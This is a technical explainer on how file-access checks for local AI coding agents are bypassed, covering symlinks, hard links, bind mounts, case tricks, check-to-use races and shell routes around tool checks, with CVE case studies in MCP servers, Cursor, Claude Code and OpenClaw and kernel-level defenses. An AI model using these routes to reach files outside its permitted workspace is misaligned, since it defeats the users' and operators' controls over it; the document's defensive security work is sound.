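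An allowlist can also admit a forbidden file if the file has a second path that starts with the allowed root. The path to `payroll.csv` in the table is one example, and a symbolic link in the workspace can provide another. Both look like paths to ordinary workspace files, so the allowlist admits them unless the program resolves them first.

Wrongful refusals also carry risk. A user who tires of approving harmless requests may allow the parent directory, which can expose far more than the original mistake would have.

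Many policies combine allow and deny lists. A developer might allow the whole project and then deny `.env`, a file that often contains passwords and access tokens. Claude Code checks deny rules first, and an allow rule can't override them. But the project's allow rule also covers `.env`, so only the deny rule protects it. If a request uses another name for the file and the check doesn't recognise it, the allow rule applies and the request succeeds.

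## Why can a forbidden file be reached under another name?

Several paths can lead to the same file. Bishop and Dilger's *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* compares a path to an indirect pointer, because the kernel has to go through directories to reach the file. Unix identifies the file itself by the number of the device that holds it and an inode number, which identifies the file's record on that device. A prefix rule checks only the path, so it can miss a forbidden file that is reached by a different path.

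In *Where Do You Want to Go Today?*, Chari, Halevi and Venema describe the relation between files and names as murky. A file can have more than one name, a name can change while programs are running, and the result of a lookup can depend on the current directory.

Suppose a rule lets an agent open anything in the workspace `/home/anna/shop` except `.env`. A request can get around the rule with five kinds of second name:

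| Second name | What the check sees | What the system opens | Does resolving the path first cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative step upward | A path that begins with the workspace's path | A file outside the workspace | Yes |
| Symbolic link | A path inside the workspace | The file at the end of the link | Yes, if the check refuses whatever it can't resolve |
| Hard link | An ordinary file in the workspace | A file that also has a name elsewhere | No |
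| Second mount | A path the rule doesn't mention | The same directory that the rule does mention | No |
| Equivalent spelling | `.ENV` | `.env`, on a disk that ignores case | Only if resolving returns the spelling on the disk |

### Relative steps and symbolic links

A program can get the wrong path if it resolves `..` as text. Deleting each `..` and the name before it turns `photos/../notes.txt` into `notes.txt`. But if `photos` is a symbolic link to `/srv/media/photos`, a Unix kernel follows the link before it steps up, and opens `/srv/media/notes.txt`. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025), a post on the Go programming language's blog, reports that Windows does resolve `..` as text, and opens `notes.txt` even if `photos` doesn't exist.

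Experienced Unix programmers have made this kind of mistake. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel describes building Janus, a sandbox that intercepted system calls and checked them against a policy. At first, Janus resolved paths in a separate program outside the kernel, and its result sometimes differed from the kernel's. For instance, the watched process might have a different root directory from that program, and `/proc/self`, where Linux shows a process information about itself, leads to a different place for each process. The developers fixed this by having the kernel resolve each path on behalf of the watched process. Garfinkel advises developers to avoid duplicating the operating system's work "at all costs".

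A flaw in Anthropic's Git MCP server had a similar fix. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the server's tool for adding files to a repository did not check whether their paths stayed inside it. A path containing `..` could therefore add a private key from elsewhere on the machine, and another Git tool would display its contents. Version 2026.1.14 passes the paths to Git's command-line program, which rejects any that lead outside the repository.

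A path that goes through a symbolic link can look ordinary, because the redirection is stored on disk rather than in the path. The link has to be in the workspace, but putting it there isn't difficult. A shell command can create one, and Neil notes that an archive can contain one, so unpacking a stranger's zip file may be enough.

The Filesystem MCP server resolved symbolic links but still allowed access through links that led outside the allowed directories. Beber's *EscapeRoute* traces this flaw, CVE-2025-53109, to the server's error handling. The server correctly raised an error for such a link, but the same error handler also dealt with files that didn't exist yet, for which the server can only check the directory that will contain them. The handler therefore checked the directory containing the link, which was allowed, and approved the original path.

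As a result, the server could read or change any file that the account it ran under could access. Beber showed that an attacker could use this to run a program, because macOS uses certain files to decide which programs to start at login, and the server could now write those files. In one test, after Claude had accessed a directory that was not on its list, it remarked that it had done so and that this might be a security vulnerability.

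Beber reported the flaw on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released a fix on 1 July. According to OSV.dev's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), its severity score is 7.3 out of 10, the same as that of the sibling-directory flaw in the same server. This flaw was more serious than the equal scores suggest, because a link could lead anywhere on the disk.

New files make links harder to check, because a tool that writes files has to accept some paths to files that don't exist yet. According to OSV.dev, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, had a flaw in how it checked these paths. If a link in the workspace pointed to a nonexistent file outside it, the check could approve the path, and the first write then created the file outside the workspace. Version 2026.2.26 works out where such a link would lead before it approves the write.

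GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996, the flaw that let Claude Code read a denied file through a link, has different severity scores in different databases. GitLab lists every version before 1.0.120 as affected and scores the flaw 6.5 ("medium"), while OSV.dev carries GitHub's score of 2.3. The two scores use different versions of the scoring system, and GitLab rates the loss of confidentiality as high while GitHub rates it as low. GitLab's rating seems closer to the truth for anyone who relied on a deny rule, since people usually deny access to a file because its contents are sensitive.

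### Hard links and second mounts

A directory is essentially a list of names, each paired with an inode number. *Symbolic link vulnerabilities* (Lettieri, 2023) explains that a hard link is one more such pair. If `/home/anna/.ssh/key` and `/home/anna/shop/notes.txt` are paired with the same inode number, they are two names for one file, and neither is the original. The second name contains no redirection, so there is no such thing as "following a hardlink" (Orlitzky, 2020). Resolving the second name therefore returns `/home/anna/shop/notes.txt`, which is a correct canonical path inside the workspace.

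Hard links are more limited than symbolic links. According to Lettieri, they can't point to a directory or to a file on another device, so a workspace on its own disk can't contain a hard link to a key in the user's home directory.

The kernel also counts how many names each file has, and a check can use this count. GitLab's *GHSA-3jx4-q2m7-r496* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw that let its file tools follow hard links to files outside the workspace. The flaw mainly affected users who had restricted the tools to the workspace, a setting that is off by default. OpenClaw's fix refuses hard-linked files, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25512*.

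Chari and colleagues consider refusing all links both too strict and not strict enough. Some programs have good reasons to give a file several names. Old newsgroup software, for example, stored an article once and linked it into every group in which it appeared. An attacker could also block access to a file by creating another hard link to it. And a refusal that checks only the final file misses a symbolic link higher up the path. A file's link count is also a crude measure, because it shows that another name exists but not where it is, and the other name may well be in the workspace too.

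Their alternative, `safe-open`, refuses links only after the lookup has passed through a directory that another user could have altered. They tried it on several Unix systems and concluded that it could be deployed without breaking existing software. However, it protects one user from another, so it would do little to restrain a local agent, which normally runs under the same account that owns both the workspace and the key. `safe-open` would therefore trust directories that the agent itself had altered.

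Linux can also give a whole directory a second path by attaching it at another place in the file tree, which is called a bind mount. If an administrator attaches `/home/anna/shop` at `/mnt/project`, `/mnt/project/.env` and `/home/anna/shop/.env` are the same file. Resolving either path leaves it unchanged, because a mount isn't a symbolic link. A rule that denies one path therefore doesn't match the other.

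An allowlist can fail if someone bind-mounts a private directory inside the workspace, because every file in that directory then has a canonical path that begins with the allowed root. Neil notes that creating a bind mount takes administrator rights, so an operator's mistake is more likely to cause this than an injected prompt. Containers routinely use mounts to bring in project files, so operators have many opportunities to make that mistake.

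For a short list of forbidden files, a program can compare file identities instead of paths. It opens the requested file, reads its device and inode numbers, and refuses access if they match those of a forbidden file. This normally catches symbolic links, hard links and second mounts. The stored numbers need updating, though, because many editors save a file by writing a new one and moving it into place, which changes the inode number. The check also can't protect a file that doesn't exist yet.

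### Names that a file system treats as equal

Most Macs and Windows computers ignore capitalization in file names. A check that compares the exact text can therefore treat two spellings of the same file's name as different names.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had this flaw in 2025. It asked the user to confirm before the agent changed certain configuration files, such as the one that lists the MCP servers to start. According to Lakera, a security company whose researcher Brett Gustafson reported the flaw, the check looked for the exact spelling of each protected name, so a request with different capitals skipped the confirmation and still changed the file. An attacker could use this through prompt injection to make Cursor run a program of their choice. MITRE's *Cursor IDE* (2025) gives the flaw, CVE-2025-59944, a severity score of 8.1. Version 1.7 fixed it by normalizing each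 path and ignoring case in the comparison.

Cursor's separate command-line agent had a related flaw. GCVE's *Cursor CLI Agent* (2025) says the flaw affected versions up to 1.7, and that as of 3 October 2025 the developers had written a fix but not yet released it. The two programs protected different configuration files.

Lakera concludes that safeguards should be based on intent rather than syntax. That would be hard for a file check, which receives a path but not the reason for the request. Cursor's fix instead improved the syntax check.

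Ignoring case is safe in a deny rule but can expose files in an allow rule. A case-sensitive file system can hold `Data` and `data` as separate directories, and a rule that allows one would then also allow the other. Resolving the path helps only if the function returns the name as it is stored on disk, and some functions keep the spelling used in the request. If the file doesn't exist yet, there is no stored name to return.

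Accented letters cause the same problem. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, can represent é as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent. The two forms look identical, and macOS normally treats them as the same file name, but a raw text comparison treats them as different. A check can convert both names to one form before comparing them, as long as it uses the same rules as the file system.

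### The gap between check and use

Even a correctly resolved path can lead somewhere else a moment later. A check-to-use race takes three steps:

1. The file tool resolves `/home/anna/shop/reports/may.csv`, finds that it is inside the workspace, and approves it.
2. Another process replaces the `reports` directory with a symbolic link to a directory elsewhere.
3. The tool opens the approved path, and the kernel follows the link out of the workspace.

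Bishop and Dilger identify two conditions for an exploitable race. The program must rely on an earlier result after some interval, and an untrusted party must be able to change what the name refers to during that interval. They express the second condition as a formula. Let w(I, x) be true if an untrusted user can change what x refers to during the interval I. For a file f inside the directories d₁ to dₙ,

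w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f),

where ∨ means "or". One replaceable name anywhere in the path is enough, because changing a directory changes the meaning of everything after it. Code written by a model can usually rename anything in its workspace, so every name below the workspace's own directory meets the condition.

Even a very short interval between the check and the use can be exploited. Naeem and Henry (2026), in *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, studied a race in runc, a program that sets up containers. The median interval was at most 28 microseconds, yet the attack succeeded in 603 of 2,000 ordinary runs. When their tool, Chronos, paused runc during that interval, the attack succeeded in all 100 runs. Success rates vary widely between races. They cite earlier measurements of a different race on four systems, where the rate ranged from less than one in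 a million to 12%. Even a low rate gives little protection against code that can keep retrying all day.

An unsuccessful attack can also make a vulnerable program look repaired. On versions with known flaws, checkers that examined only the outcome wrongly reported a fix more than 800 times when the intended change had not taken effect before the program used the file. Chronos made no such mistakes because it requires positive evidence that the fix worked and otherwise returns no verdict.

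GitLab's *GHSA-x82f-27x3-q89c* (2026) describes such a race in the file-writing function of OpenClaw, an agent. The race could cause the function to create files outside the permitted directory or erase the contents of existing ones.

Checking the path a second time shortens the interval but doesn't remove it. Bishop and Dilger explain that once the kernel has opened a file and returned a handle, the handle refers directly to that file, and changing names can't redirect it. A program can therefore open a file first and check its identity through the handle before reading anything. This works less well for writing, since opening can itself create a file or erase an existing file's contents.

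### Letting the kernel refuse

The better fix is to check the path and open the file in a single operation. The program opens the allowed directory once and keeps the handle. For each request, it gives the kernel this handle and a path relative to the directory, and tells the kernel to refuse any path that leads outside. The kernel enforces this limit as it looks up each name in the path and, if the lookup succeeds, returns a handle to the file it found. Another process therefore has no chance to redirect an approved path before the file is opened.

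Since version 5.6, Linux can confine a file lookup to a directory through the system call `openat2` and its option `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. According to the Linux manual page *openat2(2)*, the option rejects absolute paths, absolute symbolic links and any step that leaves the directory. If the kernel can't verify that an upward step stayed inside, perhaps because another process was moving directories, it returns an error, and the program can try again. The older call `openat` also takes a directory handle, but the handle alone gives no protection because, as a Go developer noted when proposing a safer interface, `openat` allows absolute paths, upward steps and links that lead out of the directory.

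Kernel implementations can also be flawed. A bug made FreeBSD's original version of the option effectively insecure, and FreeBSD 13 replaced it with a version modelled on Linux's.

Go's version is `os.Root`, added in Go 1.24. A programmer opens a directory as a root and then opens files through it. Upward steps (`..`) and relative links still work if they stay inside that directory, so the restriction should rarely affect ordinary projects. Neil warns that paths with many directories can take much longer to open this way.

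This method doesn't fully work on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser. Its file interface has no equivalent of `openat`, so `os.Root` remains open to races when Go code runs there. The Filesystem MCP server also runs on Node.js, so its developers would need an addition outside the standard interface to use this method. Huang and colleagues recommend that MCP developers handle link races at the moment of access, but they found that the official TypeScript toolkit, which many Node.js servers use, has no built-in function for confining paths.

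Every file operation needs the same protection. According to OSV.dev's *GHSA-rm5c-4rmf-vvhw*, OpenClaw used handles to protect some operations, but still checked a path first and acted on it later when removing files and creating directories. The maintainers rated this as medium severity and fixed it in version 2026.3.31. Some system calls don't accept the restriction. Naeem and Henry note that `mount` takes its source and target as paths and has no equivalent of `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, so a program that checks a path before mounting it is still vulnerable to a race condition.

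This method doesn't block hard links either. The kernel finds the link's name without leaving the allowed directory, so it allows access even if the file has another name outside. It also allows access through bind mounts unless the program adds the option `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`, which blocks paths that cross any mount. The Linux manual advises against using that option indiscriminately because many systems rely on bind mounts. Magic links are special entries under `/proc` that behave like symbolic links and can lead out of a container. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks them, but this may change, so the manual recommends adding a separate option against them. According to the Go documentation, `os.Root` doesn't block special files in `/proc` or device files, through which programs communicate with hardware.

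Restricting access to an allowed directory doesn't enforce a deny rule inside it, such as one for `.env`, so a change of letter case or a link within the project can still bypass that rule. Moving the secret out of the workspace avoids the problem if no hard link or mount in the workspace still leads to it.

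## Does a check in the file tool bind the code that the model runs?

A file tool's check applies only to requests that go through the tool, even if the tool resolves every path correctly and has the kernel refuse any that lead outside the workspace. If the model can also run a Python script, the script can bypass the check by requesting a forbidden file directly from the kernel.

### Complete mediation

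*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) dealt with this problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to use data or another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that performs this check had to resist tampering, "always be invoked", and be small enough to test completely. Anderson reasoned that any programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards.

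A Honeywell computer of the time failed this test. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but a program had to call the operating system to read or write data on a device, and the operating system did this on the user's behalf with the memory limit suspended. The operating system and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, so the computer would still have failed if the operating system were counted as the mechanism. An MCP server is in a similar position when it acts on a model's requests with all of the user's permissions.

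Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, states the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It describes protection as an impenetrable wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. A check in the file tool acts as the guard, but it provides no wall, so by itself it doesn't stop code that the model runs from opening files without going through the tool.

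Their principle also covers initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Start-up matters for local agents because, according to NVIDIA, the commands that launch MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. Hooks, which are commands that an agent runs automatically at certain events, often do too.

### Two routes to the same file

Suppose a rule in the file tool denies `.env`, and the product also offers a shell. The model then has two routes to the file:

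```
file request   →  file tool  →  path check     →  kernel  →  .env
shell command  →  shell      →  Python script  →  kernel  →  .env
```

The path check applies only when the model opens a file through the file tool. If code that the model runs opens the file directly, the kernel's ordinary permission check allows it, unless the operating system also enforces a rule for the sandbox.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code separates permissions by tool, and each rule begins with a tool's name. The built-in tools for reading and searching files need approval to go outside the working directory. The shell tool can run a built-in set of read-only commands without approval.

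The code editor Cursor has a file, `.cursorignore`, where users list files that its AI features should not access. When a user complained that the agent could still read these files from the terminal, a reply on Cursor's forum, in *cursorignore ignored for command prompt functions*, called this a known limitation and quoted Cursor's documentation, which says the ignore file can't block the terminal or MCP tools. The reply advised users with sensitive files to require approval for every terminal command and not to pre-approve commands that print files.

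A later bug report, *cursorignore blocks file read and bash commands, but not the Grep tool*, describes a different gap. A user running a version from February 2026 found that the ignore file now affected terminal commands, though inconsistently, while the built-in search tool did not apply it. This is one person's report, but it shows why testing one tool reveals little about another.

### Two flaws in Anthropic's Git server

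Even a product without a shell can leave some file accesses unchecked, because a tool built for another purpose may also open files. For example, Anthropic's Git MCP server lets a model use Git, a program that records versions of a project's files. Two flaws let the server's tools return the contents of files outside the project.

The first, CVE-2025-68143, was in `git_init`, the tool that created new repositories. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), the tool accepted any path, and any directory it turned into a repository became available to the server's other tools. A prompt injection could make the server turn a directory of SSH keys into a repository, and the tools that display changes could then return the keys in their output.

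A check on those later calls could easily miss the violation, which happened earlier, when the server created a repository outside the workspace. Each later call stays inside the repository it names, so it passes a comparison with that repository's root. Huang and colleagues, who analysed both flaws in a survey of MCP servers, conclude that the check has to come before the server creates the repository. Anthropic removed the tool in version 2025.9.25 because the server was only meant to work on existing repositories.

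Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata made the first report, and a co-author of the paper by Huang and colleagues wrote the patch. According to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, the company reported the flaw on 24 June 2025, and the report was marked "informative" the next day, meaning it was not accepted. Cyata then looked for more direct harm and sent a second report on 6 July. Anthropic reopened the case later that month and accepted it on 10 September.

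Cyata also found that a setting was meant to confine the server to a repository the user named, but the server never compared that setting with the repository named in a call. This flaw has a separate entry, CVE-2025-68145. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic fixed the flaws Cyata found in two releases, 2025.9.25 and 2025.12.18.

Neither release fixed the second flaw, CVE-2026-27735, which let the server's `git_add` tool accept paths outside the repository. The tool stages files, meaning it selects them for the next version Git records. It passed the chosen paths to GitPython, a library that converted them to relative paths without checking where they led. The library then copied each file's contents into the repository's database.

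The tool's reply only acknowledged that it had staged the file. The contents appeared later, when another tool displayed the staged changes, and that second call contained no outside path for a check to catch. Huang and colleagues define disclosure in a way that covers a whole sequence of calls. Let π be the sequence, E(π) the set of file accesses it causes, R(π) the text that its calls return, and B the set of accesses that the tools' stated purposes and the user's set-up justify. The sequence discloses a file f that it should not if

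(f, read) ∈ E(π) \ B, and the contents of f appear in R(π).

One call can read a forbidden file and another can return the text that reveals it, as the staging and display calls did here. A check on the staging call would have been enough, provided it compared each path with the repository's root before reading anything.

A staged file's contents could also leave the computer without the model displaying them. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026), a commit could include the file, and the next push would send it to a remote server.

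Handing work to Git's command-line program, as the fix does, needs care too. Cyata also found, in CVE-2025-68144, that the server's tool for viewing changes passed one of its arguments to Git unchecked, so Git could treat the argument as an option and overwrite a file.

The severity scores for the first flaw show that such tools fit the usual categories awkwardly. GitLab rates it 8.8 ("high"), while MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025) gives 6.5 ("medium"). The lower score, from a newer version of the scoring system, is based on no harm to the Git server itself and serious harm to other systems. That describes the flaw well, because the server kept working normally while it exposed files unrelated to Git.

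### Filters on command text

A developer who can't send every file access through one tool may try to inspect commands before they run. A filter can search a command for forbidden paths, such as `.env`, or for the names of programs that read files.

However, a command can open a file without containing its path. If a user asks for a word count of every file in a project, the model may write a script that loops over the directory and opens `.env` with the rest, though neither the command nor the script contains that name. Hostile code can avoid the name on purpose. The filter can also block a harmless command, such as one that adds a sentence about `.env` to the project's instructions.

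No filter can correctly determine from the text of every script whether it would open `.env`. Take any program that never opens that file and add a last line that does. The new script opens `.env` if and only if the original program finishes, so a filter that was always right could also determine whether any such program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. A filter could catch every script that opens `.env` by refusing any it can't fully analyse, but it would then block much of the work people want an agent to do.

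Filtering by program name is no stronger. Wang and Zheng point out that hostile code can rename a program or reimplement what it does. According to NVIDIA, attackers often get around lists of approved commands by having an approved tool call a restricted one. Many development tools exist to run other programs, so approving one can mean approving whatever it runs.

Sandlock, Wang and Zheng's sandbox, inspects the arguments of new programs only to help decide when to tighten the kernel-enforced restrictions that provide the protection. In their example, Sandlock responds to the start of `curl`, a program that transfers data over a network, by flagging the event and cutting off network access for the rest of the run. Sandlock doesn't give its inspection code file paths, because another thread could change a path between the inspection and the moment the kernel reads it again.

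Text filters are more useful for deciding when to involve a person. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's manual mode runs recognised read-only commands such as `ls` and `git status` without asking, and requests approval before other commands. If it fails to recognise a harmless command, the user gets an unnecessary question. Mistaking a harmful command for a harmless one is worse, because the command runs without approval. Even a command that is correctly classed as read-only can do harm if it reads a secret.

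People who see many approval requests tend to accept them without reading. NVIDIA's testers therefore want a separate approval for each action that would break the sandbox's limits, and they reject designs in which one approval covers many later runs. They consider command filters redundant when the operating system enforces proper limits, but potentially useful if the sandbox is badly configured.

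### Restrictions inside the Python interpreter

Another approach is to change Python itself, which the product might do by replacing the `open` function with a version that checks paths, or by preventing scripts from loading modules that start other programs. This acts while the script runs, so it can catch a path that wasn't in the script's text.

In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) considered systems where users could program only in approved languages such as FORTRAN, with a supporting program controlling what their code could access. The main weakness was that a user might escape from the language and run arbitrary machine code, which would bypass those controls. In FORTRAN, writing outside the area set aside for a program's data was generally enough to do this.

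Anderson wrote that such a system would have to keep code strictly separate from data and check every reference to data, every jump to another part of the program, and every input and output operation. Anderson thought an interpreter might manage this but warned that it could be too slow for some uses.

Replacing `open` in Python covers little of that list. Many libraries for spreadsheets, images and numerical work contain compiled code that can make system calls without using Python's `open`. Python also lets a running script inspect and alter much of the interpreter's state, which may include the restriction. A developer could remove the compiled libraries and block the features that expose the interpreter, but the environment would then be of little use for data analysis, and a single overlooked function could still let a script bypass the restriction.

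An interpreter can be an effective security boundary if its language is small enough. Anderson was more hopeful about query languages, which only let users request information from a database. Such a language should refer to data by name and offer only the functions that the job needs. It should not let users build complex functions, and it should have no direct link to a general programming language.

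Restrictions in Python are still good at preventing accidents. If a script tries to save its results in the wrong directory, a modified `open` can stop it and return a clear error message that the model can use to correct the path. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised that, in systems with no real protection, features that prevent mistakes could make it likely that any breach was deliberate, but they thought it wrong to claim that such features provided any security.

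### When a tool-level check is enough

A tool-level check can be enough if the model can't run code and every tool that touches files applies the same correct check. Anderson similarly concluded that a database query system could be secure even on a Honeywell machine with a weak operating system, as long as it checked every reference to the data and its users could only make queries. The remaining risk was a hidden flaw planted in the query system or the software beneath it.

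An assistant that only searches and reads a company's manuals could meet these conditions. Docker's documentation describes an ignore file, `.agentsignore`, that works roughly this way across a set of file tools. Listings and searches skip the ignored files, and the read and write tools refuse them, even if a file doesn't exist yet. The tools resolve symbolic links and relative path segments before matching. But if a developer adds a shell to the same agent, the ignore file no longer limits what the agent can reach unless something else applies the same rule to the shell.

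It can be hard to tell whether a model can run code, because a tool that writes files can let it do so indirectly if another program later treats one of those files as instructions. Cyata found that the Git server could run an attacker's program when the model also had a tool for writing files, although neither tool was presented as a way to run programs. The company advises users to review which MCP servers they run together. Huang and colleagues likewise warn that two tools can each stay within their own limits and still break the overall restriction when one reads what the other has written. The two conditions therefore apply to the whole set of tools, and someone has to check them again whenever a user connects another server.

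## What changes when the operating system enforces the path rule?

When the operating system enforces a path rule, the rule applies to a Python script as well as a file tool, because both need the kernel to open a file. The kernel also resolves the path, so no other program has to determine in advance where it leads.

Local agents use three operating system mechanisms to enforce path rules. Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a process restrict itself, Seatbelt is the sandbox built into macOS, and a private set of mounts gives a Linux process its own version of the file tree. Each enforces whatever policy the product supplies.

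### How Landlock applies a rule

Landlock has been part of Linux since version 5.13. A program can use it without administrator rights, which suits an agent that runs under a developer's own account. Suppose an agent wants to run a script that may change files in `/home/anna/shop` and may use the standard programs in `/usr`. The official documentation, by Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes a set-up that amounts to four steps:

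1. The program creates a ruleset and lists the kinds of action it wants to control, such as reading, writing and deleting files. The kernel will refuse every action on this list unless a rule allows it.
2. The program opens each allowed directory and adds a rule that links the directory's handle to the permitted actions. Here, `/usr` gets reading and running programs, and `/home/anna/shop` gets writing as well.
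3. It sets a flag that stops it from gaining extra privileges by starting programs such as `sudo`, which normally run with administrator powers.
4. It applies the ruleset to itself and then starts the script.

The process can add restrictions later but can never remove these, and every process it starts afterward inherits them. *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025) reports an independent test in which researchers opened a shell from inside a text editor and found that the same restrictions applied to it. All their attempts to use `sudo` also failed. The paper credits Landlock with blocking a change to a program's permission settings, but ordinary Linux ownership rules are a more likely explanation, because Salaün lists such changes among the actions that Landlock can't yet control.

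The text `/home/anna/shop` matters only in step 2, when the program opens the directory. After that, the rule is attached to the directory itself. When the script tries to open a file, the kernel resolves the path and checks for rules on the file and on the directories that contain it. A path that starts in the workspace and then goes up to `/home/anna/.ssh` leads to a file with no allowed directory above it, so the kernel denies access. It denies access to the sibling directory `shop-old` for the same reason, despite its similar name.

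Landlock also prevents check-to-use races, in which an attacker changes a path between the check and the file's use, because the kernel checks the file that its own lookup found. A change made before the lookup affects which file the kernel checks, and a later change doesn't affect the request. Wang and Zheng keep all of Sandlock's path-based access control in Landlock for this reason.

A process can stack up to 16 rulesets, or layers. Let L₁, …, Lₖ be the layers, each a set of rules (d, A), where d is a directory and A is the set of actions the rule permits there. Let D(f) contain the file f and every directory above it. For an action a that all the layers control, Landlock allows a on f only if

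for every layer Lᵢ, there is a rule (d, A) ∈ Lᵢ with d ∈ D(f) and a ∈ A.

The ordinary permission check has to succeed as well, so Landlock can only take access away.

Rules within a Landlock layer only add permissions, so a rule on a subdirectory can't withdraw what a rule on its parent has granted. A policy such as "everything in the project except `.env`" is therefore awkward to write, because the program has to list the permitted files and subdirectories one by one. Salaün recommends granting access low in the directory tree, for example by making `~/doc` readable and `~/tmp` writable instead of making the whole home directory readable.

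### Second names, old kernels and open handles

Landlock handles most of the alternative paths that defeat a text comparison. The kernel resolves symbolic links and relative components such as `..` before it checks access. A rule on a directory also applies when the directory is reached through a bind mount. A sandboxed process can't create its own mounts, and it can't move or hard-link a file into a directory where the file would become more accessible. A script therefore can't link an SSH key into the workspace and read it there.

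Landlock does allow access to the key through a hard link that was in the workspace before the sandbox started, because the link gives the key a path inside the workspace. It also allows access to a private directory that an operator has mounted inside the workspace.

Containers often build their file tree by merging several layers of files with OverlayFS. Landlock treats the merged directory and the layers beneath it separately. A rule on a layer has no effect on the merged directory, so the developer has to write the rule for the directory that the code uses.

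Landlock doesn't restrict files that a process opened before applying the ruleset. If an agent opens a private file and then starts a script that inherits the handle, the script can read the file. Landlock also can't yet hide a file's basic details, so a script that has the path of a forbidden file may still be able to get the file's size and the time it last changed.

Protection depends on the kernel version too. Before its third version, Landlock could not restrict truncation, so a process without permission to write to a file could still cut it short or empty it. Salaün advises developers to apply whichever restrictions the running kernel supports and drop the rest, reasoning that some protection is better than none. That is reasonable for a program that restricts itself in case it has a bug, but riskier for an agent that runs unreviewed code, since the user may rely on a restriction that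 the program has dropped. The kernel's checks can also have bugs. One, since fixed, could give a process wider access when someone moved a directory out of a bind mount.

### The guarantee in two lines

A system-enforced rule makes it possible to state what code can reach without first examining the code. Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, used Landlock to confine shell commands while they trained a language model to work from the command line. Let P be a process and all its descendants, W the working directory, and R a fixed list of read-only system paths. Their sandbox aims to guarantee that

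writes(P) ⊆ W

reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R

where ⊆ means "is contained in" and ∪ combines two sets. Whatever the command does, every file it changes is in W, and every file it reads is in W or on the list.

Neither line limits what happens inside W, so a command can delete the whole working directory and still satisfy both. Su and Wen reject commands that match common patterns of recursive deletion, but such a text filter will miss some destructive scripts. The second line keeps the user's keys private if R contains only a few system directories, but it guarantees almost nothing if R includes the whole disk.

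The first line's effect depends on which actions the ruleset lists. The permissions that Su and Wen publish for W include writing, creating and removing files, but not truncation. Read literally, this omission causes one of two problems. A command could empty a file outside W that the user's account may change if the ruleset doesn't control truncation, while many programs couldn't overwrite existing files inside W if it does. Salaün recommends always treating writing and truncation together.

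### Seatbelt and private mounts

On macOS, the product writes a Seatbelt profile, which lists the operations a command may perform and the paths it may perform them on. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex chooses a profile to match the user's sandbox mode and runs each command through Apple's `sandbox-exec` program, which applies the profile. The kernel then checks the operations of the command, and of any process it starts, against the profile.

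Because the profile contains paths, the product has to supply the right ones. If `~/.claude` is a symbolic link to another directory, Claude Code denies access to both the link's path and the real location. Seatbelt can control more than files. Claude Code uses it to block Apple Events, the messages one Mac application uses to control another, because a command could otherwise use them to make a program outside the sandbox act for it.

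Linux can instead give a process a private set of mounts. Both Claude Code and Codex do this with bubblewrap, a small open-source program that needs no administrator rights on most systems. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) sets out how Codex uses it when commands may write to the project:

1. Bubblewrap creates a new mount namespace, which is a separate list of mounts that only the sandboxed processes use.
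2. It attaches the computer's whole file tree as read-only.
3. It attaches the project directory again at the same path, this time as writable.
4. It attaches the project's `.git` directory once more, as read-only.
5. It starts the shell that will run the command.

The order of the mounts matters because each one covers part of the one before. Paths look the same as they do outside the sandbox, but a program can't change files elsewhere in the home directory because they are on a read-only mount. The spelling of the path makes no difference, since the kernel checks the mount where the lookup ends.

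Unlike a Landlock layer, a set of mounts can easily protect a directory inside a writable one. But a mount has to cover something that already exists on the disk, so when Claude Code has to stop commands from creating a settings file, it puts an empty read-only placeholder at that path while the command runs, then deletes it. If something kills the session first, the placeholder stays there, and Claude Code may later fail to save the user's choices to that file.

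Patterns are harder to enforce than fixed paths for the same reason. A Codex user can deny access to every file that matches `**/*.env`, at any depth in the project. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that on Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, and users can limit how deep the search goes. A matching file below that depth would stay readable, and one that appears while the command is running probably would too.

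### Rules on paths and rules on labels

Landlock, Seatbelt and mounts all restrict access by a file's place in the directory tree. So does AppArmor, which administrators use to restrict programs on Linux and whose rules name paths. SELinux serves the same purpose but uses labels instead. It gives every process and file a label, and its policy lists which process labels may use which file labels. Administrators usually assign file labels by path at first, but SELinux does not use the path in later access decisions.

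Suppose each system allows an agent to use the workspace but not the user's private files:

| Event | AppArmor | Landlock | SELinux |
|---|---|---|---|
| The workspace already contains a hard link to a private key | Allows access by the workspace name | Allows access by the workspace name | Refuses, because both names share one label |
| An editor replaces a private file with a new version | Still refuses | Still refuses | Depends on the new file's label |
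| Someone renames the workspace | The rule stops matching | The rule still applies | The labels still apply |

Label-based rules work better when a file acquires a second name, while path-based rules are better at covering new files. Neither tracks a file's contents, so if a program allowed to read the key copies it into the workspace, the copy is a new file and will normally get the workspace's label.

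Labels also take more preparation than Landlock, because an administrator has to install the policy and make sure private files have the right labels. A developer's agent can quickly apply Landlock to itself. The two can be used together, since Landlock never allows access that another system has denied.

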